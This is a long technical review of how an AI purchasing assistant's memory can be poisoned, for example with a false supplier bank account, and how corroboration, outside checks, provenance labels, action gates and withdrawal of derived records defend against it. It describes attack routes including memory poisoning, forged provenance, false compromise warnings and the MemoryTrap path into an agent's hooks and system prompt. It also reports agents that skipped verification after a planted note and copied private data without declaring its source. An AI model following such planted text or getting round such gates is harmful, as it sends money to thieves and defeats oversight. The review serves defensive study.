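The assistant usually cannot tell whether an adversary controls every channel, so it has to weigh the possibility. Suppose the claim is that the supplier has changed banks. If the claim is false, an adversary controls all the channels together with probability c. With probability 1 − c, he instead controls each channel independently with probability q. Honest channels report the truth, and controlled ones always assert the claim.

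If the claim is true, all k channels assert it whether or not anyone controls them. If it is false, they all assert it only if the adversary controls every one, which has probability c + (1 − c)qᵏ. Agreement among k channels therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by

1 / (c + (1 − c)qᵏ)

This factor never exceeds 1/c, however many channels agree. The table uses q = 0.1. The last column adds a 10% chance that a channel outside joint control fails to report a genuine change.

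| Agreeing channels | No joint control (c = 0) | Joint control with c = 0.01 | c = 0.01, and channels sometimes miss a true change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9.2 | 8.3 |
| 2 | 100 | 50.3 | 40.8 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 91.0 | 66.6 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 99.0 | 65.3 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 99.9 | 59.4 |

With a 1% chance of joint control, a third channel still helps, but a fourth adds little and the factor never passes 100. Suppose that before any report arrived, the company thought there was a 2% chance that the supplier had changed banks. One channel raises that to about 16%, two to 51% and three to 65%. More channels can't raise it above about 67%. To reach 99%, the company would have to reduce c, the chance of joint control, to about 0.0002.

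In the last column, the evidence weakens after the third channel. Many honest channels that each sometimes miss a change would rarely all agree, so as channels are added, unanimity starts to suggest a common cause. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses this effect in archaeological evidence, legal evidence and a cryptographic test for prime numbers. It finds that even surprisingly low rates of systemic failure make high confidence very difficult to reach, and that some analyses of the prime test underestimate the error rate by a factor of up to 2⁸⁰.

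The values of c and q here are illustrative, and c is hard to estimate because joint compromises are rare. Sometimes a company can tell that c is high, as when anyone who controls the supplier's mailbox can reset the portal password. The chance that both are compromised is then at least the chance that the mailbox is. With c at 0.1, agreement between the mailbox and the portal can multiply the odds by at most 10. This limit comes from shared control, so it applies even to reports that pass Bara's correction for a shared document.

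Published defences that multiply error rates assume that c is zero. *Hallucination as Exploit* (Zhang, Zheng and Yang, 2026) describes a defence for agents that act on web pages. It reads each page in three ways: from its code, from the text visible in its image, and from the description it provides for screen readers. A gate then trusts content only if at least one reading confirms its origin and none contradicts it. The gate let through 40% of attacks based on a false belief when it used one reading, and none when it used all three. If the readings fail independently, the chance that all three fail is at most the product of their separate failure rates. Zhang and colleagues warn that this bound no longer holds when one adversary controls both the code and the image, as whoever writes a page does.

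They also attacked several readings at once, succeeding in all 100 trials against two unprotected readings and failing in all 300 against protected ones. Neither result tests the independence assumption, because attacks on single readings had already succeeded every time without protection and never with it. The experiment therefore supports protecting each channel but does not indicate how large c might be.

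### A check outside the adversary's control

An additional channel provides much stronger evidence if an adversary who controls the others is unlikely to control it too. Suppose the purchasing manager phones the supplier, and an adversary who controls the other three channels has only a 5% chance of also controlling the call. If the supplier confirms the change, the total factor rises from 91 to about 1,820, and the probability that the change is genuine rises from 65% to about 97%. If the adversary were certain to control the fourth channel whenever he controlled the other three, its confirmation would raise the probability only to 67%.

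*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) uses a simulated local electricity grid to test an outside check on an AI agent. Too much solar power can push the grid's voltage too high, so the operator limits how much each solar installation may export. The agent proposes raising some of these limits. A gate then simulates the result and approves the request only if the voltage stays within 5% of its nominal value everywhere. The agent and the gate rely on the same estimate of the grid's present state, which depends heavily on readings that the solar installations send through their vendors' cloud services. The adversary controls those readings and knows the operator's model. Few other measurements overlap with the solar readings, so the adversary can lower the estimated voltage without setting off the usual tests for bad data.

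Xia's outside evidence came from customers' smart meters, which the adversary could not alter. The check takes four meter readings near the affected installations, adds the simulation's predicted voltage rise to each, and rejects the request if any total exceeds the limit. The full version also applies part of the request as a trial and compares the actual change in voltage with the prediction. Xia tested 1,654 requests, all deliberately close to the limit.

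| Gate | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests rejected without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation with bad-data tests | 95% | 3% |
| The same with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 51% |
| The same with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 100% |
| Asking the solar installations again and comparing the answers with the estimate | 94% | 3% |
| Comparing four meter readings with the estimate | 58% | 4% |
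| Recalculating the result from four meter readings | 3.2% | 21% |
| Recalculating it and applying a trial step | 3.1% | 22% |

Asking the same channel again barely helped, because the adversary repeated his false values. A stricter threshold reduced the damage only by rejecting most or all of the safe requests. The meter readings helped most when the gate used them to recalculate the answer. When the gate only compared them with the estimate, the adversary could keep each distortion small enough to pass as meter error.

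Feeding the four readings into the estimate also worked less well. With both methods calibrated to the same rate of false rejections, the improved estimate let through 31.9% of unsafe requests, compared with 8.4% for the recalculation. The estimate averaged the honest readings with the false ones, which typically removed only about a sixth of the adversary's distortion. Giving all the solar readings very little weight cut the estimate's share of unsafe requests let through to 10.4%, but the operator would have to know in advance which channel to distrust. For the purchasing assistant, this suggests that a bank's reply naming a different account holder should stop the payment rather than count as one vote against three.

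Xia then let the adversary design attacks against each gate. One attack got 87% of unsafe requests past the full check. The simulation predicted the rise in voltage from the output that each installation reported. An installation that falsely reported nearly full output seemed to have little room to produce more, so the predicted rise was too small. Xia corrected this by starting from the limits the operator itself had set, and the best attack then got 20% of unsafe requests through. The best attack against the estimate with meter readings got 78% through. An outside reading is therefore not enough if another input to the same calculation comes from the adversary.

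Accidental errors in shared records caused similar failures. The grid has three electrical phases, and the operator's records show which phase each installation and meter uses. When those records listed the wrong phase for an installation, the ordinary gate approved 42% of unsafe requests and the full check still approved 12%, partly because the gate uses the same records to interpret the meter readings.

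In these tests the adversary had less than C5, because the substation measurements were not falsified and he never controlled the meters. If he had controlled the meters too, the two-worlds argument would have applied to the new check as well. The study also used a single simulated grid, and the adversary chose from a fixed set of attacks.

Xia also studied whether Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 agents look for outside evidence on their own. With no gate, the agents read smart meters in 89% to 100% of trials, and none of the 174 unsafe requests under false solar data led to excessive voltage. Xia then added a note, supposedly from the company managing the installations, saying that verification was unnecessary. Haiku approved two unsafe requests without reading a meter, and Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters in the wrong places. A mandatory gate outside the agent blocked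 all three. When Haiku and Sonnet could call the gate's checker as a tool, they did so in at least 93% of trials, and making it compulsory did not reduce violations. Most of the remaining violations came from the checker's own errors, so the checker's accuracy mattered more than whether its use was compulsory.

Outside checks may be harder to find for payments than for voltages. Anyone can measure a voltage with a second instrument, but only a few parties, chiefly the bank and the supplier, know who holds an account. The manager also has to phone a number that the company had before the change, because an adversary could answer the number in the new email. For questions about the assistant's own past work, the log in *Proof-of-Execution Memory* is an outside check as long as the adversary cannot alter the code that writes it.

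### Records from before the intrusion

An adversary who takes over every channel in May may not have controlled them in March, so records from March can be outside evidence if the adversary cannot rewrite them. *Witnessd* (Condrey, 2026) describes a way to protect such records, as part of a system for showing that a person typed a document. Like MemLineage, the program keeps a log in which an earlier hash exposes any later edit. It also sends the latest hash to outside services. One signs it with the current time, and another places it in the public Bitcoin ledger.

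Condrey assumes that an adversary cannot compromise all these services at once. The log will also preserve a false number if the adversary already controlled the supplier's mailbox in March, or controlled the computer before it made the record. The company has to start the log before it needs the evidence, because nobody can create it afterwards.

If the assistant has a protected record of the supplier's old account number, paying that account is safer than paying the new one. The assistant cannot tell from the record whether the supplier has since changed banks, because the record would be the same either way. But if the supplier never changed banks, the payment reaches the supplier. If the supplier has closed the old account, the bank would normally return the money.

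A record of an agreed procedure can be more useful than the number. Suppose the company and the supplier agreed in March that a named employee would phone to announce any change of account. If nobody has phoned by May, the missing call is evidence against the new number. To remove that evidence, the adversary would have to know about the agreement and imitate the call.

### Delay and limits on what the assistant can lose

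Delay can expose the adversary if it gives a truthful report time to arrive. While the assistant holds the first payment to the new account, the real supplier may notice that its money is late and phone the company. But if the adversary keeps control of the channels and the supplier stays silent, the assistant will have no better evidence after two weeks than on the first day.

Some facts change on a known schedule, which makes unexpected changes easier to notice. Patil's RAGShield raises an alarm when an official figure, such as a tax amount announced each autumn, changes outside its usual period. Used alone, this check caught 22 of 100 attacks, mainly those that reused an earlier year's figures. An adversary who knows the schedule can avoid the alarm by waiting for the usual period. Suppliers don't change banks on a schedule, so the company would have to apply a waiting period to every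 change.

A limit on irreversible actions works even if no truthful report arrives. Zhang and colleagues designed a gate that refers an action to the user when the evidence is incomplete but the action can be undone, and blocks the action when necessary information about origin is missing. In a test with a real browser, it referred five of 35 legitimate actions to the user and allowed no unsafe actions. Payments to a new account are often hard to reverse, so the company needs to decide how much it is willing to risk.

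The ceiling on corroboration gives a way to set that amount. Let P be the probability that the change of account is genuine, L the loss if the assistant pays a thief, and D the cost of delaying a genuine payment. Paying at once has the lower expected cost only if

L < D · P / (1 − P)

Suppose a delay costs the company $200. With the 2% starting probability and three agreeing channels, the assistant should pay no more than about $370 without further checks. Adding more channels that an adversary could take over together never raises the limit above about $410, but the manager's phone call to the supplier raises it to about $7,400.

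The limit has to apply to the total the assistant sends to the new account before someone confirms the account. Otherwise, an adversary could split a large theft into many small invoices. It is also safer for the bank to enforce the limit, because someone who takes over the company's own action gate can't change it there.

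## Withdrawing conclusions after a compromise is found

Suppose the supplier discovers in June that an intruder took over its mailbox in March and sent out a false account number. The supplier phones the company, which deletes the March email and the account record from the assistant's store. But the payment rule, the supplier summary and the note about the May payment still contain the number, so the next payment can still go to the intruder. The company has to withdraw everything the assistant concluded from the email and keep what it concluded from other sources.

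Ordinary memory systems rarely withdraw conclusions when the records behind them are invalidated. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, deleted, corrected or otherwise invalidated source records in six existing systems, including Mem0 and A-MEM. Between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected records remained available to the agent, and more than 92% of the later actions they traced still used invalid information. None of the six systems tracks what depends on a deleted record, so these figures show how much invalid information remains after ordinary updating.

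### Why a false record will probably get in

Xu and colleagues give a simple model of the risk. Let p be the probability that one contact with outside content leaves a poisoned record that the system can later retrieve. After N contacts, the probability of at least one such record is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If p is one in a thousand and the purchasing assistant reads 50 outside messages each working day, the probability reaches about 63% after 1,000 messages, or four weeks. After 3,000 messages it is about 95%. Screening that halves p only doubles the time it takes to reach the same risk.

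The model assumes the messages are independent trials with the same p. In real attacks, the messages are often related. If an attacker sends the same text 1,000 times and the assistant stores either every copy or none, the probability that any copy is stored stays at one in a thousand. An attacker who learns from failures could raise p over time.

The model also assumes that nobody finds or deletes a poisoned record. If poisoned records are instead removed after an average of T messages, the store holds pT of them on average. With p at 0.001 and T at 500, that average is 0.5. Screening lowers p. Quick withdrawal lowers T, but only if it also removes the records derived from the poisoned ones.

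### Conclusions that keep their reasons

*A Truth Maintenance System* (Doyle, 1979) describes an AI program that withdraws conclusions when they lose their support. The program stores each conclusion with its justifications, each of which is a set of beliefs that together support the conclusion. It keeps the conclusion as long as every belief in at least one justification still holds. When it withdraws a belief, it rechecks the conclusions that rely on that belief, then the conclusions that rely on those. Circular support does not count, so the program withdraws two conclusions whose only support is each other.

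In *An Assumption-Based TMS* (1986), de Kleer labelled each conclusion with the sets of assumptions it ultimately depends on. The program can then identify which conclusions hold under different assumptions without repeating the reasoning. A company that doubts an email could check which stored conclusions hold if the email is genuine and which hold if it is false.

Such labels hold more information than a list of roots. A list that names the email and the manager's approval as the payment rule's roots doesn't show whether the rule needs both or whether either is enough.

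### A false conclusion with a hidden second support

Suppose the assistant's store holds six records. Three are roots: the March email (E), an entry from the company's supplier register (R) and the manager's approval (A). The assistant derived the other three from these roots. In April a clerk copied the account number from the email into the register, but nobody told the assistant.

| Record | What the store gives as its support | Label in the store | Label if the store included the copying |
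|---|---|---|---|
| Email | None; it is a root | {E} | {E} |
| Register entry | None; it is a root | {R} | {E} |
| Approval | None; it is a root | {A} | {A} |
| Account record | The email, or the register entry | {E} or {R} | {E} |
| Payment rule | The account record and the approval | {E, A} or {R, A} | {E, A} |
| Supplier summary | The account record | {E} or {R} | {E} |

When the company withdraws the email, the account record is still justified by the register entry. The record therefore stays in use, as do the payment rule and the supplier summary, and the assistant keeps paying the intruder. If the store had recorded the link from the email to the register entry, that entry would also have been withdrawn, followed by the account record, the rule and the summary, leaving only the approval.

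The company could find this copy by searching the store for the account number, but that search would miss a derived note that the supplier's bank details need no further checking, because the note does not contain the number. The company also has to correct the register, or the assistant will read the false number there again.

### How four recent systems withdraw records

*PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes its system as truth maintenance for memories written in natural language. The system gives each record one of four states: active, needs verification, historical only or superseded. When new evidence arrives, a language model judges which old records it replaces, and the system marks them as superseded. It then follows the stored links, marking claims that relied on a superseded record as needing verification and decisions that used those claims as historical only. The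 states affect how highly records rank in a search, but the system deletes nothing. A doubtful record can therefore still reach the model, so an action gate would have to check each record's state before a payment.

The researchers tested PACMI on 100 cases, each with six old memories, one new item and three questions. It answered 99% of the questions correctly, compared with 90% for the best alternative. Most of the improvement came from a separate check for questions that assume an outdated fact. Without that check, errors on the 100 questions of this kind rose from 3 to 50. Without propagation along the links, errors rose from 3 to 11 across all 300 questions, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.057). With so few memories in each case, the model usually received the new evidence anyway, so the test is weak evidence of how PACMI would perform with a large store.

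Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, test a harder situation, in which the assistant learns of a problem but isn't told which conclusion it undermines. For example, an assistant checks a software library and records that it passed. The library depends on a component signed with a particular key. Many sessions later, the user mentions that the key is no longer valid, and later still asks the assistant to publish the library. The user doesn't connect the key to the library in either message.

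Tether, a dependency-tethered memory, stores each passed check with the exact versions of the objects it relied on. When the agent retrieves the check, Tether follows these links through the whole store. If anything upstream has failed or has a newer version, Tether marks the result as unsettled, and the agent has to check again. With GPT-6 Luna and an otherwise identical memory without links, the agent published 62% of the objects whose failure lay upstream. With Tether, it published 0.3% and ran 37% fewer checks than an agent that checked every object each time. Without links, the agent still published 25% of these objects even when the model could see the whole store both while writing notes and while using them.

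MemoRepair, the system by Zhao and colleagues, takes every affected record out of service before it repairs any of them. It then recomputes a record, has a model rewrite it from the remaining evidence, or leaves it out. A rebuilt record returns to service only if it passes validation and any other rebuilt records it needs have returned too. Since repairs cost time and computation, MemoRepair chooses which ones to attempt by maximising

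Σ xᵢ(wᵢ − λcᵢ), with xᵢ ≤ xⱼ whenever record i needs record j

Here xᵢ is 1 if the system tries to rebuild record i and 0 if not, wᵢ is the record's value, cᵢ is the resources needed to rebuild it, and λ sets how much those resources count against that value. A standard graph algorithm finds the exact optimum.

When the set of links was complete, no invalid record remained available, which follows from the design. MemoRepair restored at least 91% as many records as a system that attempted every possible repair, using 57% to 76% of the resources. But after deletions, the exhaustive system restored only 24.6% of the candidate records on one benchmark and 5.5% on the other. Many records need the deleted source as an input, so most records removed by a deletion stay unavailable.

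*MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses an idea from databases, where a change takes effect only when the program commits it. The agent first writes a record as a draft. MemTX checks the draft's evidence, dates, ancestors and conflicts with other records before committing it, and blocks irreversible actions while drafts are pending. If the agent later revokes a committed record, MemTX also revokes the beliefs derived from it, quarantines the derived summaries until they are rebuilt, and flags any actions that depended on the record.

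In 24 simulated refund episodes with each of five models, MemTX led to no irreversible actions based on a wrong value. The eight alternatives led to such actions in 12.5% to 50% of episodes. A program also checked 5.5 million possible states and found no violation of MemTX's rules, but the check covered only stores with up to four records and three simultaneous transactions.

Most of these tests concern facts that honestly changed:

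| System | Event that starts the withdrawal | Who supplies the links | Adversary in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACMI | New evidence replaces an old fact | The benchmark | None |
| Tether | A key, component or other object fails or gets a new version | A language model, from conversations | None |
| MemoRepair | A deletion, a correction or a change to a tool | The benchmark, with random losses in one test | None |
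| MemTX | A false tool result, a late or conflicting write, or a leak of private data | The agent, when it writes a record | Scripted false results, but no attacker who adapts |

The low error rates of these systems are weak evidence of how well they would work on a poisoned store. An attacker, unlike someone making an honest change, has a reason to hide links and may have used a route that left none.

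### Missing links

Losing even a few links can leave many false conclusions in service. Zhao and colleagues deleted links at random and measured how many affected records remained available. In a chain of k links, the probability that at least one is missing is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ, where q is the share of links lost. A chain of 19 links gives values close to their results:

| Links lost | Affected records still available | Prediction for a chain of 19 links |
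|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.6% | 9.1% |
| 1% | 17.7% | 17.4% |
| 2% | 34.2% | 31.9% |
| 5% | 61.8% | 62.3% |

Real graphs branch, so 19 only roughly describes how far the effects of a loss spread. Tether was less sensitive, probably because its chains were shorter. When the researchers removed 5% of its links, the agent published 5.8% of the objects with an upstream failure.

Links lost in normal use are more informative than random deletions. In Tether's main test, the user described an object's dependencies in the same message that asked for a check, and the model recorded nearly all of them. In another test, the dependencies arrived in a different session. When they came after the check, the model recorded only 65.8% of the links, and the agent published 22.1% of the objects with an upstream failure. Across the tests with different timings, the agent published one of 370 objects with an upstream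 failure when their links were complete, and 40 of 81 when a link was missing.

MemTX depends on the agent to declare which records it used. In one group of difficult cases, an agent copied private information into a shared summary and then acted on it. Every model failed all of these cases, both with MemTX and with every alternative. GPT-5.5, for example, copied the information without declaring its source, so MemTX had no link to check. If a purchasing assistant retyped an account number without declaring its source, withdrawing the original record would not remove the copy.

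### Withdrawing too much

A company that doesn't trust its links could withdraw more than they indicate, for example by restoring a snapshot of the store from before the March email. This would remove every record the assistant derived from the email, even those without links, but also everything true the assistant has learned since. The assistant would also still find the false number in the register.

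Wang and colleagues tested a less drastic version on the publishing task. After any failure, the memory treated every earlier passed check as unsettled. This version was as safe as Tether for upstream failures but required 32% more checks. The difference would probably grow if failures kept occurring, because the agent would soon be rechecking everything.

Tether also withdrew 9.6% of the passed checks on objects that were still valid, because something upstream had a newer version even though the old one still worked. Checking again does not clear the problem, so the agent has to repeat the check each time it needs the result.

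*Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tracks the support for claims in long conversations. Its program accepts a claim only if every support listed for it stands. An account number confirmed separately by the supplier and the bank would survive the loss of either source in Doyle's scheme, but this program would reject it after such a loss if the store listed both as supports of the same record. The rule protects against some hidden copies but also discards genuine confirmation.

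Withdrawing more conclusions than necessary does harm even when it fixes the original error. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with a finished project, an audit whose receipt turns out to be invalid, and a release that needs both. Leaving the plan unchanged gives an expected loss of 1/4. Resetting the status of both the project and the audit still gives a loss of 1/8, because the agent sometimes repeats finished work. Correcting only the audit's status reduces the loss to zero.

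### Errors that come back

After a withdrawal, the assistant may rebuild its summary from what remains. If a false copy has survived, the new summary will contain the same number with a newer date. Rebuilding can also introduce new errors when all the remaining evidence is true. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MemShift*, measured this with facts that an assistant works out from a person's records, such as a list of important contacts. Let m be the share of changed facts that the memory fails to notice, r the share of the rebuilt facts that are right, and a the share of the others that are right. The overall accuracy on changed facts is then

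(1 − m)r + ma

In one comparison, the person changed the definition of a category such as "important contact". A memory system that never detected such changes gave the right answer for 7.5% of the affected facts, and one that detected nearly every change and used Qwen3.5-9B to work out the new answers was right for 6.7%. Each of the four open-weight models in the study rebuilt at most 25% of these facts correctly, while ordinary code that applied the definition was right at least 91% of the time. Claude models came close to the code's accuracy when given every relevant record. These changes were honest, but a company recovering from an attack has the same difficulty rebuilding correct conclusions. It should use ordinary code to copy an account number from a verified source rather than ask a model to reconstruct it from old notes.

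How well validation catches bad reconstructions depends on what it checks. In MemoRepair's tests, checking only the format accepted 88.6% of the invalid records, and checking task performance accepted 29.8%. The full set of checks accepted none, but Zhao and colleagues caution that a record that passes can still be wrong in a later situation.

A model trained on the withdrawn material also needs repair. MemoRepair's tests included a small set of additional weights trained on past tool use. Withdrawing the stored records barely changed the old data's influence on those weights, and removing that influence required a separate change to the weights.

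### Payments already made

Withdrawing the payment rule does not return the money sent in May. The links can at least help the company find every payment that relied on the rule and ask the bank to recall those payments. MemTX labels each affected action as reversible or irreversible and logs the reversible ones for someone to undo, but doesn't undo them itself. Its labels are also fixed for each tool, even though a bank transfer may be easy to cancel for an hour and impossible the next day.

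The note about the May payment should stay in the store. The assistant did pay that account, and the company needs the note to recover its money. However, the note is no longer evidence that the account belongs to the supplier. PACMI's historical state fits this case. An alternative that rewrote old memories answered 42% of questions about the past correctly, compared with 100% for PACMI.

### Discrediting an honest source

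An adversary can also attack by getting the assistant to withdraw true conclusions. Suppose the supplier's March email was genuine. In June an outsider writes in the supplier's name, saying that an intruder sent the email and that the company should ignore the account number in it. If the assistant accepts this warning, it withdraws the correct number along with the payment rule and the summary, and the supplier goes unpaid. The outsider can then send his own account number. The assistant would normally detect a conflict with the old number, but it has already withdrawn that number.

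None of the work discussed here tests this attack. The four designs suggest different weaknesses:

- PACMI's published rules for replacing a record consider the subject and timing of new evidence but not whether its source has the authority to replace the old one.
- Tether limits the damage, because a false warning only makes the agent check again. However, a single false mention of a newer version could trigger an extra check every time the agent needs the result.
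- MemTX rejects a new claim that conflicts with one from a more authoritative source. But the agent also has a tool for revoking committed records, and an attacker might persuade it to use that tool.
- MemoRepair takes the report of an invalid source as given. Since it restores few records after a deletion, a false report could keep most of the dependent records out of service until someone reinstated the source.

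A false warning that a source is compromised does more harm when more conclusions depend on that source. A false warning about one supplier's email stops payments to that supplier, while one about the supplier register could stop payments to all suppliers.

The company could defend itself by treating a warning as a claim with its own provenance. It could require as much authority to withdraw a record as to create it, and confirm the warning by phoning the supplier on a number it already had. A warning from a less trusted source could pause payments but not delete the old account number or allow a new one to replace it. If the warning turned out to be false, the company would withdraw it and reinstate the suspended records.

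The company could also see what a warning would affect before accepting it. The program by He and colleagues can list every recorded conclusion that depends on a claim, without changing any of them. This takes less than a microsecond for a conversation of 2,000 turns. The list is reliable only if the adversary cannot alter the stored links or the conversation the program builds them from.

If the company pauses payments after each warning, an outsider who cannot change the account number could still delay the supplier's money by sending a new warning before every invoice. If the company ignored repeated warnings, it might also ignore a real one from a supplier whose mailbox an intruder had taken over.

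## Which defence answers which threat

The company that runs the purchasing assistant has eight kinds of defence available, and none of them works against every adversary. The table below considers one threat, a false account number that leads to a payment, and gives the adversary only the capability named in each row. "Prevents" means no payment follows while the stated assumption holds. "Limits" means the defence makes a payment less likely or the loss smaller. "Detects later" means it leaves evidence for tracing the attack. No study discussed here tests all 48 combinations, so many entries follow from how a defence works rather than from measurement.

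| Adversary | Content screening | Signatures | Inherited origin labels | Execution evidence | Root counting | Outside checks | Action limits | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1: places content in an untrusted source | Limits, if the text looks like an attack | Does not help: the assistant signs its own note of a stranger's email | Prevents, if the system labels every channel correctly and every copy keeps its label | Limits, if the false claim concerns the assistant's own work | Limits, if the store records shared roots and owners | Prevents, if the check comes before the payment | Limits, if the cap covers all payments to the account | Limits, if links lead to every derived record |
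| C2: controls a trusted source | Does not help: the text looks normal | Does not help: the source really sent it | Does not help, if that source alone can authorise a payment | Does not help: the lie is not about the assistant's work | Prevents, if the gate requires a second root that did not copy the first | Prevents, if he does not control the outside party | Limits, if the cap applies to trusted sources too | Limits, if someone reports the break-in |
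| C3: forges provenance | Does not help: a forged label leaves the text unchanged | Prevents, if he has no key and cannot alter the list of keys | Does not help: the gate reads the forged label | Limits, if he cannot forge log entries | Does not help: forged roots look separate | Prevents, if he cannot forge the reply | Limits, if he cannot forge an approval that raises the cap | Limits, if the derivation links are genuine |
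| C4: holds a credential to write memory | Limits, if the text looks like an attack | Detects later, if each writer has a separate key | Prevents, if the label names a writer who has no say over payments | Limits, if the false claim concerns a logged step | Limits, if one writer's records count as one root | Prevents, if the check comes before the payment | Limits, if writers cannot change the cap | Limits, if each record names its writer |
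| C5: controls every channel treated as independent | Does not help: the text looks normal | Does not help: each source signs its own false report | Does not help: every label is correct | Does not help: the log cannot show that a reply was false | Does not help: the roots are separate but have one controller | Limits, if he probably does not control the added channel | Limits, if the bank enforces the cap | Limits, if a truthful report arrives in the end |
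| C6: controls the store, the gate or the model | Does not help: he can write past the screen | Detects later, if the keys and an earlier log hash are outside the system | Does not help, if he controls the gate | Does not help, if he controls the gate | Does not help, if he can rewrite the ancestry | Limits, if the bank makes the check itself | Limits, if the bank enforces the cap | Limits, if a clean copy survives elsewhere |

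Signatures alone do little to stop someone who misuses an employee's login (C4), because the login is valid and the store signs his records. In Sharma's tests, they stopped none or almost none of the attacks by legitimate users. If each writer has a separate key, the company can find everything signed with that employee's key once it discovers the fraud. To stop the payment beforehand, the company needs a gate that checks what each writer may authorise.

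It is just as easy to overrate extra sources as a defence against C5. If there is a 1% chance that one adversary controls all the channels, agreement among them can multiply the odds that a claim is true by at most 100, so a tenth source adds almost nothing. An outside check is also an extra source, but it helps because the adversary has probably not prepared for it. That advantage can wear off. If the assistant asks the bank's account-confirmation service about every new account, an adversary who studies the company will try to control that service too.

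The C6 row understates the protection against an adversary who controls only the model. A gate that runs outside the model and checks inherited labels still blocks the payment, whatever the model proposes.

### One adversary in five steps

Suppose the company uses all eight defences. For a new account number, the gate requires two separate trusted roots, a logged reply from the bank's confirmation service, and a phone call from the manager to the supplier. The bank also caps the total the company can send to a new account in its first month. The adversary keeps each capability as he gains the next.

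At first the attacker can only email an invoice (C1). Content screening doesn't catch it, because his account number looks like any other. The origin label works because it marks the invoice and every note derived from it as coming from a stranger, so the gate blocks the payment.

He then breaks into the supplier's mailbox (C2). The company trusts that mailbox for bank details, so the label no longer stops him, and any signature the mailbox adds is genuine. Root counting still stops him, because the supplier register contains the old number and only one root supports the new one.

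Next he finds a flaw that lets him store a forged reply under the bank's name (C3). Root counting fails because the forged reply looks like a second root. The execution log still works as a defence. It contains no request to the bank about this account, so the assistant sends one, and the real reply names a different account holder.

With an employee's login (C4), he stores a procedure for paying the supplier through an older payment tool that the company never connected to the log. The assistant follows the procedure and so bypasses the log. The phone call still protects the company if the gate covers every tool that can move money.

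Finally, the attacker controls the mailbox, the web portal, the register and the replies from the confirmation service (C5), so every source the assistant can consult agrees. The phone call exposes him if the manager dials a number from before the attack and he has not taken over the supplier's phones. If he has taken them over, the cap limits how much the company loses before the supplier asks about its money some other way. The company can then withdraw the false records and prevent the next payment.

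### What each defence needs from the others

Signatures stop few attacks by themselves, but inherited labels depend on them or on something equivalent. All the guarantees in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* depend on authenticated channels, for example through signed tool responses or connections in which both ends prove their identity. Labels also need a check that the system acts on. In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, attacks succeeded as often as before when the model named its sources in its notes but nothing checked them.

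Louck also removed the parts of the TMA-NM design one at a time. Without origin labels, attacks succeeded as often as against an undefended agent: 44% of blatant ones, 28% of disguised ones, and 22% of those written with knowledge of the defence. Without the rule that lets two trusted parties vouch for a value, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 77% of its legitimate tasks instead of 96%. Removing the log of the gate's decisions affected neither attack success nor task completion, because the log is used only for later investigation.

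Inherited labels, root counting and withdrawal all use the same derivation links, so one missing link can defeat all three. Suppose the assistant fails to record that its payment rule came from a stranger's email. The rule doesn't inherit the stranger's label, may count as separate evidence, and stays in the store when the company withdraws the email. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment by Shang and colleagues in which an agent learned new procedures from old ones, some of them harmful. Deleting only the harmful originals recovered little of the lost performance, while deleting all their descendants recovered more but not all of it.

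### Components that take several defences down together

The gate is the most important of these defences. Labels, execution evidence, root counting and outside checks all produce verdicts that only the gate enforces, so an adversary who switches it off defeats all four. The adversary can get the same result without switching it off if the assistant has a payment tool that bypasses the gate.

The supplier register is a shared component that is easier to overlook. If it holds both the supplier's account number and its phone number, one intruder can change the account number the assistant checks against and the phone number the manager calls. The manager is a shared component too, because confirmations, phone calls and warnings about compromised sources all depend on the same person.

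If the same model writes the assistant's notes and screens them, text that misleads it during writing may also mislead it during screening.

An adversary who starts with little access can sometimes reach these components. *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), from the software-security non-profit OWASP, describes how this happened with MemoryTrap, the flaw that Cisco found in Claude Code. A developer copied a code repository and approved installing a package that the agent had suggested. The hostile content then reached the agent's memory, its global configuration for hooks (scripts that run automatically), and, through the stored memories, its system prompt. The attack began as C1 and ended inside what most defences treat as the trusted base. Anthropic closed that route by removing user memories from the system prompt.

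### Costs when nobody is attacking

Most messages the assistant reads are harmless, so a small rate of false alarms can matter more than a high rate of detection. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured this by running four simple defences on conversations that contained no attacks. The test agent ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with the Mem0 memory system and answered 255 questions about five long conversations, three times for each defence.

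A filter with eight fixed text patterns and a check on origin never blocked anything. The conversations contained no origin data, so the origin check could not have blocked anything, and its result is not evidence that such checks do no harm. A model that screened incoming messages blocked 0.4% of them. Another filter used the same model to judge memories after retrieval. It dropped 2.2% of them, and 14.9% of the questions lost at least one memory as a result. In an audit of 50 drops, only two had any basis in the memory's content.

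None of this detectably reduced the accuracy of the answers, but the study was too small to rule out a loss of a few points. Of the 50 audited drops, 26 removed a relevant memory, but only three turned a right answer into a wrong one. A chat assistant can often answer from its other memories, but a payment may depend on a single account record, so the 14.9% is the more worrying figure for the purchasing assistant. The filter also received each memory without the question or the original message, and it dropped the same memories repeatedly, 2.4 times each on average, so the same supplier could go unpaid month after month.

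Running all four defences used only 4.5% more tokens. False alarms can do much more harm in other settings. Bhowmik cites an AgentDojo result in which an injection detector cut GPT-4o's success on harmless tasks from 69.0% to 41.5%.

Checks on origin take little computing time. TMA-NM's gate takes 1.3 microseconds per decision, compared with about two seconds for a call to a model judge, and Ouyang and Hou report less than a millisecond per operation for MemLineage. The delay comes from people, who must review the payments that the gate doesn't allow automatically. Louck found that the gate allows a payment on an untrusted number automatically only if enough trusted parties vouch for it to meet the rule's requirement. If a company raises that requirement from two parties to three, every such payment with exactly two parties vouching for it goes to the manager. None of these studies measured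 how long managers take to answer such requests, or how carefully they read them after they have already handled many.

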